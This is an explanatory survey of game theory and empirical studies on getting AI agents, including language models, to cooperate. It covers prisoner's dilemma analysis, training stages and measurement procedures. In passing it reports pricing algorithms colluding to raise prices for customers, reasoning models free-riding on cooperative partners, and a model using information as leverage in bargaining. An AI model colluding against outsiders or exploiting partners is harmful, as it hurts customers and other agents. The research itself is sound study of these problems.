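# Methods for producing cooperative behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

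## Why AI agents fail to cooperate, and what success would mean

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, affect one another's results. The agents might be pricing algorithms in one market, cars at one junction, or language models that negotiate for different companies. Developers usually train each agent to do well by its own measure, and in many settings this leaves all of the agents worse off than they could have been. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the web. Crawlers gathering training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting sites, and their combined traffic took some of the sites down, making them unavailable to every crawler.

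Researchers call this a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so. Two research traditions try to make AI agents cooperate in these situations. Preference learning fits an agent's objective or behaviour to judgements of which outcomes are better, so it changes what the agent pursues. Multi-agent coordination research mostly changes how agents learn, which partners they train with, and the rules under which they interact.

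### A single round of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below to test language models. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
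| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Collective welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, is 2 if neither agent cooperates. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2, so the sum rises to 3 if one cooperates and 4 if both do.

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better in both cases, so it is the better choice whatever agent 1 believes about agent 2. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and get 1 point each.

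Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Letting the agents talk first doesn't help by itself, because promises don't change the payoffs and defection still dominates.

The standard game-theoretic argument for defection assumes that agent 1's choice carries no information about agent 2's, which may not be true of two copies of one language model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of decision theory on which an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice.

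### Why independent learners drift to defection

Most AI agents learn their behaviour in training rather than working it out from a payoff table. They often learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and a policy gradient method adjusts the network's parameters directly. The agent plays many games, and the method compares the reward from each with a baseline, such as the average. It makes the actions from games above the baseline slightly more likely and those from games below it slightly less likely. Over many updates, the expected reward tends to rise.

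In independent learning, each agent runs this procedure separately and treats the others as part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls such an agent a naive learner. At each step, it moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own expected return, given what the other agents are currently doing.

The single-round game is simple enough to see exactly where this leads. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. Agent 1's expected payoff is

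$$V_1 = 2pq + 0 \cdot p(1-q) + 3(1-p)q + 1 \cdot (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 2q.$$

The slope in $p$ is −1 for every value of $q$, so every update pushes agent 1 towards defection, however cooperative its partner is. The same holds for agent 2. If both agents start out cooperating 90% of the time, their payoffs fall from 1.9 each to 1, even though neither makes a mistake. Each step towards defection raises an agent's own payoff a little and lowers its partner's by twice as much, but the agent's update does not include the partner's loss.

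### Repeated play

Agents that will meet again can make their future cooperation depend on how the other acts now. Suppose another round follows each one with probability $\delta$, so neither agent knows which round will be the last. If they did know, both would defect in the last round because nothing follows it. They would then defect in the round before as well, since cooperating there could not change what happens in the last, and so on back to the first. Now let both agents follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever.

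An agent that keeps cooperating expects $2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 2/(1-\delta)$. An agent that defects now takes 3, then gets 1 in every later round, for a total of $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \geq 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \geq \frac{3-2}{3-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting, and the denominator is the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. At $\delta = 0.8$, the value in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments, a pair plays five rounds on average, and steady cooperation is worth 10 against 7 for defecting at once. At $\delta = 0.3$, cooperation is worth about 2.9 and defection about 3.4, so the threat of punishment is too weak to deter defection.

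The threat is also credible. Once either agent has set off the trigger, the other is certain to defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. But permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the repeated game at every value of $\delta$, because an agent that cooperates alone loses a point each round. Whether a pair of agents reaches this equilibrium or the cooperative one depends on how they learn.

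Independent learners mostly reach the equilibrium in which everyone defects. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on the infinitely repeated game 50 times, using exact gradients to rule out sampling noise, and the agents learned to defect with high probability. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the cooperative equilibria as "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise their own reward. Language models also tend to defect when developers train them independently.

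The likely reason is that a threat only works on an agent if its partner reacts to what it does. Early in training, policies are close to random and react to almost nothing. Defecting against such a partner earns an extra point every round with no later penalty, so both agents learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate (to cooperate with those who cooperate and withdraw cooperation from those who do not).

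This is only a tendency, and at least two well-documented methods avoid it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games, half against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. These agents converged to cooperation. Agents that trained only against another learner converged to mutual defection, and so did agents that were told their partner's identity at the start instead of having to infer it from play. The drift toward defection therefore depends a good deal on which partners the agents train with and what they know about those partners.

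The other exception is a proof about Q-learning, in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023). A Q-learning agent keeps a table estimating the future reward of each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In this paper, both players share one table and remember only the previous round. If the starting estimates are optimistic enough, the pair provably moves from mutual defection to a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after a round in which both players made the same choice and defects after a round in which they differed. As the players keep defecting, the estimate for defection falls to its true, low value, while the estimate for cooperation, which they haven't tried, stays high. Because they share a table, they then switch to cooperation at the same time and learn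 that it brings both of them a higher reward than mutual defection.

The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 do not meet a condition of the theorem. Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round, so a defector gains 3 − 2 = 1 now and loses 2 − 1 = 1 in the next round. Because the next round may not happen, the expected loss is always smaller than the gain. Pavlov can deter defection only in games where mutual cooperation is worth more, relative to the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, than it is here.

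### Other games, and three kinds of failure

Cooperation can also fail when nobody has a reason to defect. Suppose two cars must clear a lane for an ambulance. If both pull left or both pull right, each scores 2, and otherwise each scores 0. In a common-payoff game like this one, all agents receive the same reward, so the only difficulty is coordinating. Hammond and colleagues ran a version of this game with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on the US convention of yielding to the right and the other on the Indian convention of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

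A stag hunt lies between the two games. Its payoffs match the prisoner's dilemma table, except that a lone defector gets 1 instead of 3. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag together (2 each), either can catch a hare alone (1, whatever the other does), and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, even in a single round. An agent whose partner cooperates with probability $q$ expects $2q$ from the stag and 1 from the hare, so it should cooperate whenever $q$ is above one half. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner. Independent learners that start with a high enough probability of cooperating will reach the best outcome unaided, because the slope of an agent's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is $2q - 1$, rather than −1 as in the prisoner's dilemma.

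Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began as an equal mix of six language models, and let the higher-scoring models take over. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff fell from 1.10 to 1.00, the mutual-defection level. In a stag hunt, which has its own payoff scale, the same selection pressure raised the average from 3.67 to 5.00. A method's success on stag hunts may therefore be due to the game rather than the method.

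Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs among agents with the same goal, such as the two cars. Conflict occurs among agents whose goals differ but overlap, and includes any outcome from which some agent could do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection at 1, 1 therefore counts as conflict, although nobody is fighting. As a larger example, they cite tests by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a pollution limit. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

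Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or that the designers did not want. Pricing software that adapts to competitors spread among German petrol stations from 2017. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, estimated that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across non-monopoly markets. Bertrand and colleagues note that, in this research, margins rose only where several competitors used such tools, as one would expect if the algorithms had learned to stop undercutting one another. Their own proof, in which two learners escape mutual defection, also describes the formation of a cartel if "cooperate" means "keep the price high".

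Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because more capable agents are also better at acting on harmful incentives.

### What each tradition changes, and what the designer must control

Preference learning starts from comparisons. A person, or sometimes another model following written guidelines, looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each example a score $r$, so that differences in score predict the choices. The usual formula is

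$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

With equal scores, A should win half the comparisons, and with a 2-point lead, it should win about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to score well on the reward model. Some variants skip the reward model and train the agent directly on the comparisons. Developers of chat assistants commonly use some form of this method in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant.

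Whether a learned reward preserves a social dilemma can depend on what the judges see. Suppose they see complete records of the prisoner's dilemma and always prefer the higher total. A reward model that tracks the total gives each agent 4 points if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating adds one point whatever the partner does. In the notation above, each agent now tries to increase $V_1 + V_2 = 2 + p + q$, whose slope in $p$ is +1. This makes the dilemma a common-payoff game that is easy to solve. If each judge instead sees only one agent's side and rates how well that agent served its own user, the fitted reward will reproduce the dilemma, because the judge will prefer the 3 points from exploiting a cooperator to the 2 from mutual cooperation.

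Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, made the first kind of change by hand, without human comparisons, by giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. They point out that this amounts to one super-agent controlling both players. It works because someone sets both agents' objectives. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing objectives, or using methods that need every agent to run the same learning algorithm, will help much where private, self-interested developers build their agents separately. Tewolde and colleagues similarly worry that prompts and fine-tuning for good behaviour depend on each user or provider choosing to apply them.

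The options differ mainly in where they need the designer's hand:

| What changes | Example | What the designer must control |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Rewards fitted to human comparisons, or summed across agents | The training of every agent whose selfishness would do damage |
| Learning | Opponent shaping, which takes account of how an agent's actions change what others learn | The agent's own training, and usually some information about its partners' rewards or learning |
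| Partners | Training against a varied pool | The pool of partners during training |
| Rules | Contracts and reputation systems | The platform on which agents meet, including any enforcement |

The traditions overlap. Summed rewards, for example, come from multi-agent research but change objectives. In practice, the last column is a more useful guide than the traditions. A company that runs all the robots in a warehouse can set every objective. A company that sends one purchasing agent into an open market controls little beyond that agent's training, and the market's operator may control the rules but none of the agents.

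### Four tests of success

The cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative, is the obvious score for any of these methods, but it does not measure how payoffs are divided. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the total payoff in a round is always 2 plus the number of cooperators, so the rate determines only the average total. Two pairs of agents can therefore have the same 50% rate and the same total but divide it differently. If a pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, each agent averages 1.5. If one agent always cooperates and the other always defects, the cooperator averages 0 and the defector, who exploits it, averages 3.

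Outside such small games it is often unclear which actions to count in the first place. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a game called Coins, in which two players move around a small board. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever collects it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. No single move is "cooperate", so they compared strategies by their results:

| Strategy | Score when paired with itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
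|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Unconditional cooperation has a perfect cooperation rate and the best score when paired with itself. However, it scores far worse than any other strategy against a defector, and its partner does better by defecting. The tit-for-tat variant cooperates until its partner's accumulated gains from deviating pass a threshold, then defects for long enough to cancel them. It scores 5 points lower than unconditional cooperation when each is paired with itself, but its partner does better by cooperating.

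Grim trigger's threat works in theory, but the version tested in Coins played almost exactly like a pure defector. It treated any departure from its own cooperative plan as a betrayal, even though many different moves in the game are harmless.

Four tests cover most of what the cooperation rate misses: collective welfare, resistance to exploitation, performance with unfamiliar partners, and no harm to outsiders.

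Collective welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues scale it so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates, which allows comparison across games. The total doesn't show how fairly the payoff is divided. Lerer and Peysakhovich defend using it for the symmetric games they study, but add that people also care about how a payoff is divided, so asymmetric games require reporting individual payoffs too.

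Exploitation means one agent gaining at the expense of another that keeps cooperating, and testing for it requires a hostile partner. Piche and colleagues trained language models on a game in which two agents exchange messages and then propose how to split coins that they value differently. Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards earned 49.9 each when paired with each other. Against selfishly trained agents, they earned 17.5 while their partners earned 50.6. Two selfish agents earned 27.5 each, so the cooperators would have done better against selfish partners by being selfish too. A tougher test is to train a new agent to beat the one being tested. When Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in the game Coins, the new agent learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with the tit-for-tat variant.

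Agents that train together can also develop habits that other agents don't share, as the two driving models did with their national conventions. High scores in self-play, where an agent is paired with copies of itself, are therefore weak evidence of how well it will cooperate with others. The third test uses cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs and, ideally, also pairs them with other developers' agents and with people.

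Harm to outsiders needs a separate test because collective welfare counts only the players. Suppose the two agents are sellers, and cooperating means charging a high price. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their total payoff from 2 to 4, at their customers' expense. A method that passes the first three tests would make this cartel richer, harder to undercut and easier for new sellers to join. Tewolde and colleagues give a warning of this kind about their own cooperation mechanisms. The test requires an evaluator to decide in advance who outside the game could lose, and to measure their losses alongside the agents' gains.

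## Measuring how cooperative a language model already is

Two language models can respond very differently to the same game and the same prompt. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The models scored similarly on coordination games. Affonso attributes the gap in cooperation mainly to how each developer trains its models, because the developer predicted it better than model size or reasoning ability did. A designer who starts from a language model should therefore measure how often it cooperates before applying any method, since a method that produces 70% cooperation would be a large improvement for GPT-5 Nano but no improvement for Claude Opus 4.6.

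### What post-training rewards

Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good responses to a range of prompts, called demonstrations, and training makes the model more likely to produce them.

Preference optimisation comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r$ to human comparisons and then train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

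$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood after demonstrations. The second term penalises drift away from that earlier model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For the policy that maximises the expression above, the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared, which leaves

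$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}, \quad d = \log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}.$$

Training adjusts $\pi$ until this formula fits the judges' choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The formula then gives the judges' choice only a 53% chance, so training keeps widening the gap.

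For mathematics and code, developers often replace human judgement with automatic checks. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

None of these objectives includes another agent's payoff, and a judge who rates only how well a response serves its user may reward defection in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) suggests instead that human feedback favours cooperative answers and so makes models generous by default. The judge normally rates a single response and never sees its effects over 200 rounds with the same partner.

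### Three stages of training, compared

Separating the effects of the training stages requires models whose developers have published a checkpoint, or saved version, from each stage. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used seven such model families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and took three checkpoints from each: the base model, the model after training on demonstrations, and the model after preference or reward training. They call the third checkpoint "aligned", which refers only to its training stage, not how it behaves. Four of the aligned checkpoints were trained with DPO, two with RLHF and one with GRPO.

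The 21 checkpoints played seven games under 84 payoff settings. In each setting, copies of one checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds, seeing either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and the goal of earning the most points in the long run. The checkpoints also made one-shot decisions from prompts that mentioned no past or future rounds.

In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pool, and every unit in the pool gives $\alpha$ to every player. With three players and $\alpha = 0.6$, everyone earns 1.8 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a player who withholds while the others contribute earns 2.2. By the same grim-trigger calculation as for the prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least $(2.2-1.8)/(2.2-1) = 1/3$. In the harshest setting tested, with three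 players and $\alpha = 0.4$, the threshold is 3/4. Both thresholds are far below the actual 99% chance of another round, so self-interest did not force these agents to defect.

The table shows the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, when agents saw 40 past rounds instead of 2. The changes are averaged over the six games in which players choose between two actions.

| Family | Base | After demonstrations | After preference or reward training |
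|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu-3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

A longer record lowered cooperation in every post-trained checkpoint. Training on demonstrations accounts for about 7 of the roughly 10 points that post-training added to the decline, so preference training is not the main cause. These estimates are imprecise because the sample has only seven model families. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 points for the decline added by demonstrations. For preference or reward training, the interval runs from 6.9 points of further decline to a gain of 1.2 points, so its additional effect could be zero. In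 InternLM2, post-training made the decline smaller.

Post-training also changed how often the agents cooperated at all. These are average rates with 40 rounds in view:

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After demonstrations | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | Extract less | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | Pay to benefit the others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
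| Volunteer's dilemma | Bear a cost that only one player needs to bear | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough participants | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveller's dilemma | Claim a high amount, though undercutting pays (0–100 scale) | 40 | 67 | 62 |

In the seventh game, trust, an investor decides whether to give money to two trustees, who decide whether to return some. Post-trained models cooperated less in this game too.

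Some of the high and steady cooperation in base models probably reflects insensitivity to the payoffs, so it does not show that these models are kind or that training makes them less so. Three of the seven base models contributed at least 98% of the time in public goods games at every value of $\alpha$. One of them, SmolLM2, made almost the lowest possible claims in the traveller's dilemma, where high claims are the cooperative choice. Zephyr's base model contributed about 48% of the time whatever the return, which is close to chance. A model that ignores payoffs may well ignore history too. Post-trained models responded more to the payoffs. As $\alpha$ fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the fitted contribution rate dropped by about 10 points in both post-trained stages and 3 in base models.

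### When a one-shot advantage disappears

Testing only single decisions can overstate how much preference training improves cooperation in repeated play. In one-shot public goods games, the aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more often than the demonstration-trained ones, but in repeated play with 40 rounds in view, they contributed 0.8 points less often. Results varied widely between model families, and the advantage shrank in five of the seven. The volunteer's dilemma gives firmer evidence, because the aligned checkpoints went from 2.7 points ahead in one-shot play to 7.3 behind in repeated play, and all seven families moved in that direction.

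Repeated play differs from a single round because players see earlier choices before making new ones. If an agent withholds once, its partners may withhold too, which gives the agent a reason to keep withholding. Two models with similar opening moves can end up cooperating at very different levels if one is slower to resume cooperation.

To remove this feedback, Liu and colleagues used the same records of past public goods games for the demonstration-trained and aligned checkpoints, and either showed or hid them. When another round was likely, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in the demonstration-trained checkpoints and 22 points in the aligned ones. When the prompt announced a final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. Contributing in a final round reduces a model's payoff by the same amount whatever happened earlier and can't earn any later reward, so these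 models seem to react to past behaviour even when it doesn't affect what they can gain. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may account for part of the effect.

The prospect of future rounds also had uneven effects. In a separate test across all three stages, the researchers replaced "this is the last round" with a 99% chance of another round and an instruction to maximise long-run points. Restraint in the common-pool game rose by 15 points, public goods contributions barely changed, and claims in the traveller's dilemma fell by 13.

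Later training can raise cooperation again. Nemotron-Cascade's developer published four further training stages after RLHF. The first rewarded the model for following explicit instructions about its responses. Across five games, it raised cooperation from 38.6% to 53.1% when the model could see a record of 40 rounds, and raised one-shot cooperation by 11 points. But seeing the longer record still lowered cooperation by 11 points, and cooperation now hardly varied with the payoffs. After the last stage, which trained the model on software repairs, most of the gain remained and cooperation again varied with the payoffs. These results come from one model family, so they show only that the drop in cooperation need not be permanent.

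### Why longer records reduce cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, gave the drop in cooperation when agents see more history its name. The researchers had seven open models play copies of themselves in four games for up to 500 rounds, with 0 to 80 past rounds in view. Some memory helped, since nearly every model defected in the public goods and trust games when it had no record of past rounds. Cooperation typically peaked with five or fewer rounds in view. The researchers count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", while the other 10 stayed at 95% cooperation or above. The size of the drop varied widely among the 18. As the record grew from 2 rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92% to 21% in the prisoner's dilemma, but Mistral-7B's fell only from 38% to 35% in the trust game.

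Models seem to cooperate less when shown a long history because of what the record contains, rather than because a long prompt confuses them. When the researchers kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. In mixed pairs, agents that saw 80 rounds cooperated less than partners that saw 2, by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout.

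Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% of the time when it had to reason in writing first. These figures come from the game in which reasoning reduced this model's cooperation most. The reasoning often listed past defections at length, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

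Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on public goods reasoning that focused on long-run consequences. With a horizon of 80 rounds, its contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%, and cooperation rose in three games that were not in the training data. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning, not the action taken, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned either to look ahead or simply to cooperate. Since it played copies of itself, its near-perfect scores don't show how it would fare against a defector.

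### Forgiving chatbots and free-riding reasoners

Earlier results on default cooperation appear mixed. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play against scripted opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were unusually forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, and cooperated more than people typically do. Llama 3 cooperated in under 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated.

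Llama 2 also showed something like the reverse of the memory curse. Facing an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt included only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt included the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suspect that this apparent forgiveness came from a bias towards positive words combined with trouble in using long prompts.

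*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with an agent that defected once and then cooperated. Liu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that models often become unforgiving after a defection.

Models built to reason before answering cooperated much less than comparable models without that feature when Li and Shirado gave each model 100 trials of a one-shot, four-player public goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning version in 2. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so an experiment on GPT-4o alone is better evidence of the effect of reasoning. When the researchers made it write 15 reasoning steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%.

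Although the prompt named no goal, GPT-4o's reasoning in one trial ended with a step on ensuring self-interest. Reasoning may reduce cooperation partly because the model adds a selfish objective.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, but GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each model, the cooperation rate settled below 50%. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

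Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar split in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round a copy could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its choices were free-riding, which the researchers define as giving 5 tokens or fewer. Yet o3-mini, also a reasoning model, gave a steady 11 tokens at its medium setting and never free-rode.

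Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 of Li and Shirado's trials without extended reasoning and in 93 with it, while DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning stage, contributed in only 23. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They found that the choices of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 depended heavily on how their partner played and on its reputation. All three also cooperated almost uniformly in a harmony game, where cooperating is also the selfish choice. Older models cooperated less reliably in that game, which suggests that some of their apparent choices in the prisoner's dilemma came from a poor grasp of the payoffs.

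### Why the results conflict

These experiments differ in ways that can change the answer on their own:

| Study | Stated goal | Partners | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | Most points in the long run | Scripted, random | 100 |
| Li and Shirado | None | Copies or a mix of two models | 1, or 10 without notice |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Copies | 15 |
| *The Memory Curse* | Long-run reward | Copies | Up to 500, with a 99% chance of another |
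| *COOPSHIFT* | Most points in the long run | Copies | 200, with a 99% chance of another |

Instructions probably matter most in single-round games, where a model told to maximise its own points has a clear reason to defect. Tewolde and colleagues gave that instruction and found that recent models mostly defected. With no stated goal, the result depends on what the model assumes its task is. A system prompt can also override the model's default behaviour. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) reports a controlled case in which added instructions reversed a model's cooperation in a trust game.

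The choice of partner matters because a scripted opponent doesn't retaliate. Llama 2 lost points through its lapses against a constant defector, but they never changed how the opponent played. When two copies of a model play each other, one lapse can start a long decline in cooperation.

A model's cooperation rate under one game's payoffs can be a poor predictor of its rate under another's. With 80 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma but 4% of the time in the public goods game.

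Cooperation also changes between model generations, and in different directions for different developers. Affonso found that it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano is a very small model, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size explains part of the fall. Still, a claim that "reasoning models defect" based on o1 covers only one developer's models at one time.

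### What small open models can show about frontier ones

Developers of the most capable models rarely release the base model and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers must mainly use small open model families to see which stage of training changed a behaviour. The CoopShift results show that ordinary demonstrations can make a model more sensitive to history, and that one-shot tests can miss this change. Both findings are good reasons to run the same checks on a frontier model.

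They don't predict what those checks will find. In the public goods game, differences between model families account for 91% of the variation in how demonstrations changed cooperation, and payoff settings account for the rest. Since seven small models differ this much, an eighth trained with far more reinforcement learning could fall almost anywhere. Small models may also misread the rules, and those errors can look like defection. Larger models aren't necessarily more cooperative, either. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3-70B contributed fully in the public goods game at every history length from 1 to 80 rounds, except for a negligible dip at 2, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% when it could see two rounds to 4% when it could see 80.

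### A measurement procedure

Before measuring cooperation, a designer should check that the model understands the game. Fontana and colleagues asked their models for the payoff of each pair of actions, for past moves and for current totals, and found that including the totals in the prompt greatly improved the answers. The model's play in a harmony game is another check, because cooperating is always the best move there and a model that defects has misunderstood something. To distinguish inability from unwillingness, a designer can use tasks in which the model loses nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini did badly on such tasks through incompetence, whereas o3 often used information as leverage in bargaining.

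The main test should then vary four things:

- Payoffs: at least four values of the cost or benefit of cooperating, in more than one type of game. A rate that never moves suggests a fixed habit.
- History: one-shot decisions, then repeated play with 2 and with 40 rounds in view, or whatever the deployed agent will see.
- Partner: a copy of the model, a reciprocator such as tit-for-tat, a constant defector, and at least one other developer's model.
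- Stated goal: none, the agent's own long-run points, and the group's total.

Payoffs and history, at least, need to be tested in combination, because GPT-OSS-120B would have seemed unaffected by long histories in a test that used only the prisoner's dilemma. If the deployed agent will know when an interaction ends, the test should include an announced final round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, whereas Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and then dropped to zero.

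The average cooperation rate should be reported along with how often the model cooperates after its partner cooperated and how often it does so after its partner defected. A model that cooperates 95% of the time in both cases is easy to exploit. One that cooperates 95% of the time after cooperation but 0% after defection may never recover from a single mistake. Giving different models the same record of past moves makes these rates comparable, since each model would otherwise create its own history.

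Rounds within one game are not independent observations, so the number of separate runs determines how reliable the average is. In the traveller's dilemma with 20 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 67% cooperation over three runs, but the runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. A designer should look at the result of each run and add more runs when the results vary this much.

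The measurements also go out of date when the model is replaced. A company that measured 50% cooperation in GPT-4o Mini and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would have had an agent that cooperated 6% of the time.

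## Learning a team's objective from human comparisons

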